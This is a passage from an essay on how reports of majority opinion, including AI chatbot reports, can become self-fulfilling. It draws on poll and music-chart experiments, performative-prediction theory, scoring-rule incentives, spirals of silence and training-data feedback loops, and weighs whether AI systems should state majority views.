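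In this office the fixed points are 1 and 100. The report of 60 is neither, but it moves the group towards 100, and the group can no longer settle at 1. A much smaller error would have been enough, because a report that two people had left would have led a third to leave and started the same chain. From two upwards, the number who leave is always one more than the number reported, so the slope is 1.

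If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, everyone would have walked out without any report. A survey of how angry the staff were would find almost no difference between the two offices, so nobody could use it to predict which staff were about to walk out.

The chain can also stop partway. If the five people with thresholds from 70 to 74 instead needed 75 colleagues to leave first, the walkout would stop at 70. A false report that 70 people had left would then make itself true, because exactly 70 people would leave.

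In all these versions, people have to believe the report before they can check it. An employee who looks out of the window and sees one colleague in the car park will probably go back to work. A false report is therefore most likely to tip a group when its members can't easily observe one another. That is also when they are most likely to ask someone else what the others are doing.

### Misleading polls in Norway and elsewhere

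Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, tested whether a misleading poll could start a chain of this kind. They asked 4,582 Norwegians about compulsory measles vaccination, accepting more Syrian refugees, or both. Each new group saw a pie chart of the previous group's answers, while a control group saw no chart. The researchers based the first chart on only 10 to 15 people so that it would probably be misleading.

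On refugees, the first chart showed 40% in favour. According to Arnesen, the level in the survey as a whole was about 60%. If the slope had been 1 or more, support in the next group should have stayed at 40% or fallen, but it was 52%. The group after that saw the 52% figure, and 61% of them were in favour. People who saw a chart didn't differ significantly from people who didn't at any stage.

This result is consistent with a slope of zero, but also with a slope of 0.135. At 0.135, a chart that was wrong by 20 points would move opinion by only 2.7 points. With roughly 210 people in each half of a group, chance often produces a larger gap. The experiment is good evidence against a runaway majority on these questions, but it provides little evidence about whether polls have a small effect.

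On vaccination, the first chart showed 93% in favour. People who saw the charts agreed slightly more strongly than the others, but the difference was again not significant. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. Those who saw the charts also raised their estimates of other people's support, and the analysis suggests that this shifted their own opinions a little. On both questions, about a quarter fewer people chose "neither agree nor disagree" after seeing a chart. Polls may prompt people to take a side without much changing the balance between sides.

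Experiments on voting have found clearer effects. In a large Danish survey experiment, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues showed voters a news story about a party that was rising or falling in the polls, and voting intentions tended to move the same way (*How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior*). The stories described a trend, so the result doesn't show how voting intentions change with a party's level of support. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), people voted on how to divide $1,200 among political organisations. Seeing polls raised votes for the most popular option by 7% on average.

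Political scientists call this a *bandwagon effect*. In an *underdog effect*, news of a majority leads some people to side with the minority. Marsh (1985) notes in *Back on the Bandwagon* that both affect whether stable prediction is possible in the social sciences. The two effects can also cancel out. If a poll moves one voter in twenty to the leader and another one in twenty away, the totals stay the same although a tenth of voters have moved. Such a poll can't make itself true, because *R* describes only the total.

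### An upside-down music chart

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested self-fulfilling reports directly. Its 12,207 participants visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In two separate versions of the site, the researchers inverted the download chart after an initial period. They swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second most popular and the 47th, and so on. From then on, the chart added real downloads to these false starting counts.

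Salganik and Watts found that false popularity became at least partly real over time for most songs. But the chart as a whole did not become accurate, because the best songs regained their popularity.

In a later reanalysis, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), Arnout van de Rijt was more sceptical. He looked at the 20 swaps that had given the weaker song a false lead, judging strength by downloads from visitors who saw no counts. In every pair the lead shrank. Later visitors downloaded the original favourite more than the song that had taken its place, by 99 downloads to 58 on one site and by 75 to 74 on the other. The two accounts are compatible, because a weak song can get more downloads than it would have had without the false count while its lead steadily falls. But the experiment ended too early to show where the songs would settle.

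Van de Rijt states the general condition for a false lead to last. The next person's chance of choosing the option must be at least as high as the share of people who seem to have chosen it so far. In terms of the square, *R* has to be on the diagonal or above it. He checked several well-known experiments against this condition, including Solomon Asch's original line-judging studies, and calculated these figures from them:

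| Option that participants saw others favour | Share apparently choosing it | Share who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong line, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Plainly wrong line, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Wrong guess about which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
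| Crowdfunding project with four donations from the researchers, against one with none | 100% | 89% |

The majority influenced people in all these experiments, but never enough to sustain itself. The first hotel experiment seems to fit this pattern, since recorded towel reuse stayed well below the figure on the signs.

Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people, who chose between two options in seven cases, such as two wallpapers or two film stars as candidates for president. He had selected pairs that were hard to choose between. Among people who saw no counts of others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Other participants saw counts that initially gave this option a false lead of about 93% to 7%. Around half of the first hundred chose it, which implies a slope between 0.2 and 0.3. As real choices accumulated, the lead disappeared, and the other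 option ended up ahead in all seven cases.

In another version, participants could choose only from what two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had picked the same thing, the computer made the choice for them. The false lead now lasted in two of the seven cases, one about film stars and the other about a choice between environmental measures. Many of these participants never saw the alternative, so they may have been no keener to conform than the others.

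A chatbot that names the most popular option often names no others. A user who asks for a good hiking app and gets one name is in a similar position to van de Rijt's restricted participants, even if the user doesn't care which app other hikers use. Nobody seems to have tested whether naming only one option makes false majorities persist, but it is a more plausible cause than conformity alone.

### Speed limits and bank runs

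Private opinions mostly resemble the case with a gentle slope. People have some view of their own on refugees or speed limits, and they lose little by disagreeing with a majority they will never meet. Habits like reusing a towel probably fit this case too. The slope is steeper when people have no firm view, but none of the experiments on opinion found a slope near 1.

Tipping requires people whose reasons for acting depend on what others do. A depositor who trusts a bank completely should still withdraw money if everyone else is about to. Similarly, a messaging app is useless to someone whose friends use a different one. A report that most parents at a school are keeping their children at home could also tip a group if many parents are hesitating and none wants to be the only one. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes such cases from his conclusion, along with groups that punish deviation.

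Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers are hermits when they avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it, so a report that a road is busy may help to empty it. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes a forecast, the forecast can be correct simply because the forecaster made it. Forecasts are less able to shift the equilibrium of a group with many hermits.

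People can respond in both ways on the same topic. In the Saudi experiment, the true figure gave the men no obvious reason to change their own opinions, so it probably stayed accurate, but learning it led some of them to act differently. A true report can therefore lead people to act, as a false one can. The rise in sign-ups for the job service was far from a cascade, though the men chose at the same time and couldn't respond to one another's choices.

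### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers took up the 1954 problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions affect the data. For example, a video site that predicts you will like a clip shows it to you prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. Standard theory assumes that predictions have no such effect.

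Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a model can succeed in this setting. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that appear after its release. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would make smaller errors when each is judged on the data that appear after its own release. A stable model can be far from optimal, and its developers may never notice, because the data they collect always seem to confirm it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

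Developers often handle changing data by retraining a model on the newest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single reported percentage and squared errors, this means the slope (how much the true percentage moves when the reported one moves by a point) must stay below 1. At a slope of 0.135, each round removes about 86% of the remaining error.

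In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even if people's responses jump suddenly. His method allows a forecaster to choose between predictions at random. For example, if the members of a club all support a proposal when the reported support is 50% or less, and all oppose it otherwise, any single figure will be wrong once it is reported. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between reporting 50% and 51% is about right on average, because support is 100% half the time and 0% the other half.

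Such a forecast is useless to anyone who wants to know what the club will do, since actual support is never close to 50%. Perdomo makes the same criticism more generally: predictions can pass demanding accuracy tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different prediction would have made people far more predictable.

### Which figure is the honest one?

Suppose support for the speed limit is 48%, because residents underestimate how many of their neighbours favour it, and *R* is the same as before. If a chatbot reports 48%, support rises to 49.7%, so the report is slightly out of date once people have read it. If it reports 50%, which is false at the time, support rises to exactly 50% and the report becomes accurate.

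Oesterheld and colleagues would call the 50% figure honest if the chatbot is making a prediction. They define an honest prediction as one that matches what the forecaster believes will happen *given that the prediction is public*, so it has to be a fixed point. This definition is reasonable for forecasts, because a reader who plans around one needs it to still be right after everyone else has read it.

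For a report of existing opinion, the earlier level is the better answer. "In March, 48% supported the limit" remains true however people react, and anyone can check it against the survey. To report 50%, the chatbot would need to know *R*, including how many residents would believe the report. If half ignored it and stayed at 48%, the fixed point would be 48.9%. The two answers differ by two points, much less than the typical error when a model estimates opinion without a survey.

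Rewarding a system for accuracy doesn't guarantee that it reports a fixed point. Suppose developers score a chatbot by comparing its published percentage with the answers of randomly chosen residents, counting support as 100 and opposition as 0 and penalising the squared difference. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning an honest report gets the best expected score as long as reports have no influence. But with a slope of 0.135 and a fixed point at 70%, the best-scoring report is 73.7%, which leaves actual support at 70.5%. People's answers are easier to predict when more of them agree, so the chatbot gains a little by exaggerating the majority. With a slope of 0.3, the best-scoring report would be 85% and actual support 74.5%.

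Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the prediction with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no predictions with limited influence, they show how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring prediction as close to a fixed point as one likes. With three or more possible outcomes, such as support, oppose and undecided, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

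The incentive arises only if developers select a system for how well it scores after its reports have influenced people. Repeatedly retraining a system on fresh data doesn't create this incentive, and it leads to fixed points or close to them. In the speed-limit example, scoring the report against the town's total support instead of individual answers would also remove the problem, because a fixed point would then get a perfect score.

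In the office walkout, even a perfectly honest system would face a choice between predicting that one person will walk out and predicting that all 100 will. Either prediction would be correct if everyone believed it, so by choosing one, the system would decide whether the walkout happens.

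## How does an error in such a report spread?

Suppose half of a town's residents support the new speed limit and a chatbot reports that 60% do. Based on the response function from the American poll experiment, one such report would raise support by 1.35 points if everyone saw it. But a chatbot can give the same wrong figure to thousands of people and repeat it for months. The figure can also discourage opponents from speaking up, which misleads whoever summarises the debate next. It can also end up in the text that developers use to train later models. Researchers have measured parts of this process in people. Most of the evidence for the other parts comes from calculations and simulations, whose results depend heavily on how much people are assumed to influence one another.

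### A thousand guesses and one chatbot

Suppose 1,000 residents each guess the level of support without a chatbot, and their guesses are independent, centre on the true 50% and have a standard deviation of 19 points. A typical guess is then about 15 points out, which is worse than the chatbot's 10-point error. But high and low guesses largely cancel, so the average of all 1,000 is typically off by only 19/√1000, or about 0.6 points. If all 1,000 residents instead ask the same chatbot and believe it, they all make the same error, so the average is off by 10 points.

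Total support depends on the average belief. If each resident's opinion moves by 0.135 points for every point of error, the independent guesses shift the town's support by less than 0.1 points, while the shared error shifts it by 1.35 points.

Real guesses aren't independent, though. People share large biases about one another, and averaging doesn't remove them. In Peru, the average guess about other people's willingness to pay for climate action was 37 points from the truth. If the residents tended to guess 20 points too low, their average guess would also be about 20 points too low, and a chatbot that was wrong by 10 would halve the error. So the chatbot's error should be compared with the error people have in common. On some questions the chatbot will be more accurate, unless it learned its figure from the same people's mistaken remarks about each other.

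People also overestimate how many others believe false claims, though not true ones, according to *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It*, which reports experiments with 6,273 Americans. Exposure to a false claim increased participants' own belief in it and their belief that others believed it by the same amount. The experiments concerned misinformation in general, not AI reports, but they suggest that a chatbot could mislead people about what most others believe without mentioning other people's beliefs, just by repeating a false claim about accidents to everyone who asks about speed limits.

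Checking with a second chatbot may not help much in catching an error. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from five families, which turned arguments into social media posts or improved existing posts on 13 contested topics. The models had instructions to keep the user's meaning, but the results were slanted, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The slants were largely similar across families, perhaps because the models learned from much the same internet text. The study tested editing, and the pattern might differ when models report what most people believe, but all nine set-ups in the 2024 election study also overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity.

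A shared error can come from one line of instructions. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that uses the model Grok, and it published the button's prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested that prompt on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. Without a guideline that encouraged Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

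### The same error, month after month

Now suppose the chatbot keeps up with opinion in the town but always adds 10 points. It reports 60%, and support rises to 51.35%. It then reports 61.35%, and support rises to 51.53%. The increases quickly get smaller, and support settles at 51.56%.

In general, let *b* be the slope of the response function, *e* the amount by which each report overstates current opinion, and *d* the distance between opinion and the level it would have with accurate reports. Each report is then *d + e* above that level and holds opinion *b(d + e)* above it. Opinion stops moving when *d = b(d + e)*, which gives

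*d = be / (1 − b)*

With *e* = 10 and *b* = 0.135, *d* is 1.56 points, only 0.21 more than the effect of a single report. The formula assumes that later reports work as well as the first, and nobody has tested that over months.

It also assumes that everyone sees the reports. If only some residents do, and the others learn the true level elsewhere, the shift shrinks in proportion. The best recent figures on how many people use AI for politics come from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) gives a much lower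 figure for people seeking election information from chatbots, 8% of 5,273 adults in mid-October.

AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and it asked about AI in general, so some people may have counted the AI summaries in search results. Pew asked who was using chatbots. If the town resembled the country, the lasting shift would be about 0.33 points with AP-NORC's figure and 0.12 with Pew's. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that everyone who consults AI about politics sees the false percentage. Neither organization asked how often the answers mentioned what most people think.

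Reach is growing, however. AP-NORC (2026) reports that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and daily use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15%. But even if everyone saw the reports, the effect would stay small unless the slope were much steeper:

| Slope | Lasting shift if everyone sees the reports | If 21% see them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 (average in the poll experiment) | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
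| 0.37 (top of the interval for free trade) | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.8 | 40 points | 8.4 points |

Above a slope of 0.5, the lasting shift is larger than the error that caused it. At a slope of 1 the formula breaks down, because opinion keeps rising until it can't rise any further. Slopes that steep are more plausible for bank runs and walkouts than for private opinions. National reach figures are also a poor guide to such cases. For example, in an office where everyone reads the same AI summary of staff messages each morning, exposure is close to 100%.

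### Opponents who stop commenting

A false report can spread even if nobody changes their mind. People who think they are outnumbered may keep quiet, so anyone who follows the public debate sees fewer of them and thinks their view is even less common. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann named this the *spiral of silence* in the 1970s.

Suppose supporters and opponents of the speed limit comment on the local newspaper's website in equal numbers. After the chatbot reports 60% support, opponents become a third less likely to comment. Opponents now post 20 comments for every 30 from supporters, so 60% of the comments favour the limit. A system that summarised them perfectly would report 60% again, although real support is still 50%. If opponents became only a tenth less likely to comment, the summary would show about 53% support, and the error would probably fade over the next few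 rounds.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) simulated such a gap between private and public opinion using AI agents. Each discussion had 20 agents, whose prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose a policy privately and 4 reasons to support it. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association wanted to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Depending on the language model, between 64% and 94% of the private opponents sounded neutral or supportive in public.

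Afterwards, YS privately asked opponents running on three of the eight models how much of the group they thought was privately opposed. The true figure was 80%. The average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. A summary based only on the public discussion could have been even further off. For Kimi-K2.7, it would have shown only about 5% opposition, because 94% of the opponents conformed.

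Applying these numbers to a town would be a mistake, because the opponents' prompts said that other people seemed to support the policy and asked the agents to fit in. When YS removed both instructions, between 52% and 92% of opponents still conformed, so the instructions don't explain all of the conformity. But the estimates of opposition apparently come from agents that were given both.

The agents also responded to the truth differently from the Saudi men. A true figure changed what a substantial number of the men did. When one agent announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition, open opposition rose by more than 30 points in only a quarter of the GPT-4o discussions and in none of the Kimi ones.

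There is evidence that people misjudge private opinion on a similar scale. YS cites a 2022 study by Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, which found that Americans underestimate support for popular climate policies by nearly half. That study measures the misperception, but silence is only one possible cause. No experiment covered here has shown people an AI's false claim about majority opinion and then counted how many stopped commenting, which is the most important missing number in the calculation.

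### From posts to training data

AI systems also affect the text that later reports draw on. For more than two years, for example, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it dropped in 2026. If such a tool makes every post about the speed limit slightly more favourable, readers will overestimate support for the limit, and so will a system that summarises the posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion to a weighted average of their original opinion and what others seem to think. The weight on the original opinion is their stubbornness, *λ*. The AI edits what others seem to think by pulling every opinion part of the way towards a fixed position, as if everyone had the same extra neighbour who never changed their mind. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the AI eventually shifts average opinion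 by its one-off effect multiplied by

*(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))*

Here *1 − m* is how far the AI pulls each opinion, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). Suppose the AI pulls opinions a fifth of the way towards full support, so an average of 50% looks like 60%. With a stubbornness of 0.3, which the researchers used in some simulations, average opinion ends up 15.9 points higher. With a stubbornness of 0.865, which matches the slope of 0.135 from the poll experiment, it ends up only 1.5 points higher.

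The large effect therefore depends on people giving 70% of the weight to what others seem to think. Friends' posts might influence people more than a single poll figure from a stranger, but the researchers did not measure how much weight people give them. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of users letting the AI edit their posts, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. This result calls for the same caution because, although the edits came from a real model, the users' opinions and stubbornness were simulated.

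In this model the AI never changes. For a model with retraining, Tsirtsis and colleagues point to *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026), in which a platform predicts each person's opinion and recommends content to match, which pulls the person towards the prediction. People then discuss the topic with their contacts, and the platform retrains on the opinions that result. If it predicts everyone perfectly, and people are equally connected and equally easy to influence, the average opinion stays where it started, so retraining alone doesn't create a false majority. But people's opinions do become more alike, especially when the platform has more influence over them.

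The result changes when, in another case Wu and colleagues consider, the platform observes only some people and predicts that everyone else holds their average opinion. Suppose half the town writes online and is 60% in favour, while the other half never writes and is 40% in favour. Overall support is 50%, but the platform predicts 60% for the people who never write. If they give that prediction a weight of 0.135, and we ignore conversations between the two halves, their support rises to 42.7% and the town's to 51.35%. Retraining doesn't correct the mistake, because the platform still observes only the people who write, whose support is still 60%.

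False reports can also enter training data directly, when people quote them in articles and posts. Suppose a fifth of the text about the speed limit repeats the last model's figure, the rest reflects true opinion, and each new model adds 10 points of error of its own. The error then grows from 10 points to 12 and settles at 12.5. If half the text repeated the old figure, it would settle at 20. If a fifth repeated it but developers fixed the original cause after the first model, the error would fall from 10 points to 2 and then to 0.4. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much training text repeats AI reports of majorities. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more general proof that retraining generative models on their own output converges if that output is a small enough part of the data.

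Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show that the speed of retraining matters too. In their model, people start with rough impressions of some unknown quantity, which could be the level of support in the town. They then keep averaging the beliefs of people they talk to with the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. If the system updates too fast, it feeds the town's existing distortions back to people, and practically no way of weighting its training data is better than having no AI for every social network and level of AI use the researchers consider. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings are better in all those cases.

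The weighting alone can also do harm. If one group is twice as large as the other and both rely on the AI equally, giving the larger group more than 80% of the weight always makes people's final estimate worse. The harm increases as the groups talk less to each other.

The advice to update slowly is less useful than it sounds. Real opinion changes, unlike the quantity in this model, so a system that updates slowly will report what people used to think.

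### What stops the spread

Direct experience is a good check on visible behaviour such as a walkout, but a much weaker one on private opinions. YS's agents took part in the discussion and still formed the wrong impression, and a resident whose neighbours have all gone quiet could easily do the same.

Competing sources help if their errors are independent. A local reporter who knocks on doors will make different mistakes from a chatbot that has read the town's Facebook page. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, separate local sources improve people's beliefs on every topic, and replacing them with one general AI system makes beliefs worse on at least one. Part of this result follows from the assumption that each local source learns only from people with first-hand knowledge, which real local papers don't always do. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus*, an account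 of the work by Wu and colleagues, describes the effect of several competing AI platforms as an open question.

Several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) used chatbots to help them decide how to vote for minor offices that get little news coverage. Among the people in the Pew Research Center survey who used chatbots for election information, 71% had used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, so these people may have nothing else to check the chatbot against.

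An independent survey is the most reliable remedy because it samples everyone, including people who never comment online, and lets them answer privately. A poll of simulated residents would not work, since it could repeat the model's own error. Even a good survey measures opinion after the false reports have influenced it, and a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, too wide to detect a shift of 1.56 points. But it would easily expose a report that was wrong by 10 points. If the chatbot then reported the true level, most of the shift would disappear after that one report. In a town that has never had a poll on its speed limit, a random sample of 400 residents could distinguish 50% support from 60%.

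## Should AI systems avoid stating majority views?

Suppose the town commissions a good survey, which finds that 60% of residents support the new speed limit. A chatbot that can read the survey no longer has to guess, but it still isn't obvious that it should tell people the figure, because a true report can also move opinion. If residents had assumed that only 40% supported the limit and came to believe the survey's figure instead, the slope from the American poll experiment implies that support would rise by 2.7 points.

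### Four policies

Developers could tell the chatbot never to state majority views on contested questions. It would explain the arguments about the speed limit and leave out the survey. The best reason for this policy is that people should decide such questions on the merits, and a system that advises half the town shouldn't add social pressure to favor one side. The rule is also simple, since nobody has to judge whether a survey is good enough to quote.

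Developers could instead have the chatbot give the figure only when a user asks for it. A resident who wants to know whether the limit is likely to pass would get an answer, while one who wants to think about road safety wouldn't have to hear what the neighbours think. This leaves the choice with users, who know better than the developer why they want the figure.

A more open policy is to mention majority views whenever they are relevant and well sourced. If someone was about to spend months campaigning against the limit, believing that everyone opposed it, a friend who had read the survey would surely tell them about it. Keeping quiet because the truth might influence them would be condescending.

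The most active policy is to look for misperceptions and correct them. People who are wrong about what their neighbours believe or do usually don't know it, so they have no reason to ask. The Saudi men were in this position, and some of them acted differently once researchers gave them the true figure. If a chatbot could do the same for millions of people with a sentence, waiting for each of them to raise the subject would seem wasteful.

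### Why popularity is weak evidence about right and wrong

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 1,001 people each have a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right about 26% of the time.

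The result also depends on people judging independently. If the 1,001 people belong to 11 congregations of 91, and everyone agrees with their own preacher, there are only 11 independent judgments. If each preacher is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 53% of the time. People take many of their moral opinions from parents, churches and newspapers, and there is no agreed way to check whether those opinions are right more often than chance. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021 it found that 94% did. A chatbot in 1958 could have correctly reported overwhelming disapproval, but that would have been a very bad reason to disapprove.

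A majority view shouldn't settle a moral question, but that isn't a reason to avoid mentioning it unless readers tend to take a statement about popularity as a judgment about right and wrong.

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Many of these judgments came from American crowd workers. Visitors to Delphi's website typed in a situation and got back a short reply such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". Its developers described it as a model of people's moral judgments, not as an authority on morality.

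Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the system's replies turned a record of what some people thought into verdicts such as "It's wrong." Combining many annotators' judgments also hid their disagreements, so readers couldn't see whose values had prevailed. The developers added warnings that the system was a research prototype and shouldn't give anyone advice. They could also argue that AI systems already make implicit moral choices, so it is better to study those choices openly.

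The criticism is convincing, but it mainly concerns majority views that a system presents as verdicts. With the wording "Most of the American crowd workers we asked thought this was rude", readers would have known whose opinion it was and been able to disagree. Delphi is therefore a good argument against answering moral questions with an unlabelled average, but a weaker one against giving an attributed figure.

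Attribution may not fully solve the problem, though. *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019) describes a survey about an experiment in which participants could gain by lying. When told that the majority had not lied, respondents inferred that about 77% disapproved of lying. When told that the majority disapproved of lying, respondents inferred that only about 48% had been honest. People apparently infer approval from behavior more readily than behavior from approval, so even an attributed figure can imply approval.

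### When a true statement does harm

Bicchieri and Dimant mostly worry that messages about norms will fail or backfire. For example, a campaign that tells people how common bribery is may make it seem normal. In one experiment they describe, people repeatedly chose whether to give money to a charity or take money from it. Those who could see what others in their group did were influenced by people who took money, but not by people who gave it. The people who gave had an influence only when group members also knew that they shared an opinion about a Philadelphia sports team.

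Another of their experiments suggests that when people are unsure what the majority did, they believe what suits them. Participants had to decide whether most earlier participants had lied about a private die roll. Of those who didn't know that they would get the same chance to cheat, 47% thought that the majority had lied, compared with 63% of those who knew. Those who knew also lied more often themselves, 39% of the time compared with 29%. No such distortion appeared when the uncertainty was about what others approved of. This is a reason to be wary of a chatbot saying vaguely that "a lot of people" do something, since a user with something to gain can take it to mean that most people do.

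These findings support caution about telling people that bad behaviour is common more than they support avoiding majority views altogether. Bicchieri and Dimant themselves recommend telling people truthfully what most others think when a bad practice survives only because people misjudge one another. If moral convictions are unconditional, as Bicchieri argues, a chatbot's statistics should sway people with firm convictions less than people who haven't made up their minds.

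A true statement can still pressure someone. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who pads expenses, and the chatbot adds, correctly, that most employees who notice padded expenses keep quiet. The employee didn't ask what others do, and that information has little to do with whether reporting is right.

Philosophers disagree about when influence of this kind is manipulation. Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with Richard Thaler, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that rational persuasion respects people's autonomy, whereas using flaws in their reasoning to steer them threatens it, even if they end up better off. Neil Levy defends nudges in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), arguing that many of them work by giving people reasons. A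 default pension plan, for instance, is in effect a recommendation, which it can be sensible to follow.

Whether a majority figure gives someone a reason depends on how it influences them. A tourist who hears that most locals avoid a beach has learned something probably relevant to whether to swim there. The Saudi men learned what their neighbours would think of them, which matters to anyone who lives among those neighbours. But if the employee starts to think that keeping quiet is right simply because it is common, the figure has influenced them through a mental shortcut. The same true sentence could therefore inform one user and mislead another, and the chatbot can't easily detect which is happening.

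The developer's purpose in having a chatbot state majority views also matters. A developer could promote its own side without stating a falsehood by having the chatbot quote surveys only when the majority agreed with that side. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. Selective quotation fails this test because it would stop working if the chatbot explained how it chose its surveys. In a later abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Norm-Nudging*, Bicchieri and Dimant also list the risk that people will *perceive* such messages as manipulative or coercive. A chatbot that lost users' trust in this way would be less useful even when its figures were neutral.

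The fear that minorities will fall silent is harder to judge, because an accurate figure should discourage only people who had overestimated support for their own side. A correct report that 60% of people support the speed limit could discourage some opponents, but it could encourage others who thought only one in ten people agreed with them.

### What people believe when nobody tells them

The simplest argument for stating majority views is honesty. If a resident asks how many people support the limit and the chatbot has the survey, claiming not to know would be a lie. An open refusal would be honest, but the resident might reasonably wonder whether the answer would embarrass someone. Political parties and companies will have seen the figure anyway. George Gallup defended polls in the 1940s partly because they let the public check what politicians and lobbyists claimed on its behalf. A chatbot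 can make this check much easier.

When AI systems don't state the majority view, people may also rely on their own guesses, which can be badly wrong. The Gallup survey in 125 countries found that 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger report that, on average, respondents thought only 43% of others were willing. Someone who would contribute if most others did could therefore hold back because they wrongly believe most others wouldn't.

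The 26-point gap needs careful interpretation because saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to paying. The 69% figure is probably an overestimate of how many would pay. Someone who guessed 43% might have been thinking about what people would do. If so, the guess was a poor estimate of the survey answers but perhaps a better one of behaviour. A chatbot that corrected it should say that 69% *said* they would contribute.

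The survey measured the gap but didn't correct anyone's misperceptions. Experiments that did correct them have had mixed results. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Peter Andre and colleagues report that telling Americans how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming, or thought that people should, increased donations to a climate charity. The effects were strongest among people who doubted that climate change was a threat. But *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), by Sandra Geiger and colleagues, found that telling people in 11 countries how many others believed in human-caused climate change was largely ineffective. At most, it made people slightly more willing to express their opinions. Powdthavee and Geiger also call the evidence mixed, and add that corrections tend to work best where the misperception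 is large.

People can be just as wrong about how common bad behaviour is. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,090 Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment during an 18-month study. The average guess across three surveys was about 41%, and the true figure was 3.1%. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, whereas an earlier study had found 8.5%.

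The toxic accounts had produced a third of everything on Reddit, including harmless comments. Participants estimated this share fairly accurately, at 38% in the first survey. They seem to have noticed how much these users post and assumed that many people were responsible. In the second survey, they were good at recognising which comments the original study had classified as toxic, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the term.

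However, the correct figure depends on that definition. The study counted a comment as severely toxic if Google's software estimated that nine in ten people would see it that way. With a threshold of five in ten, 33% of accounts had posted at least one toxic comment, and the gap between belief and reality fell from 38 points to 8. "Only 3% of users post toxic comments" would be well sourced, but it could leave someone with too favorable a view of Reddit. A system that actively corrects misperceptions would have to choose a threshold, and that choice could determine how large the misperception appears.

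Lee and colleagues tested a correction by telling some of 611 participants the true figures, while the others read about the history of Reddit. The corrected group was in a better mood, saw slightly less moral decline in the country, and had a more accurate idea of how much other Americans dislike harmful content. The researchers had also expected this group to be less cynical about people and more trusting, but it was neither. The experiment didn't show whether the benefits lasted or changed what anyone did online.

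There is therefore better evidence that correcting misperceptions changes beliefs than that it changes behaviour. This weakens the case for campaigns, which usually aim to change what people do. It matters less when someone has asked a question, because a true answer can be worth giving even if it doesn't change what they do.

### Bans on polls before elections

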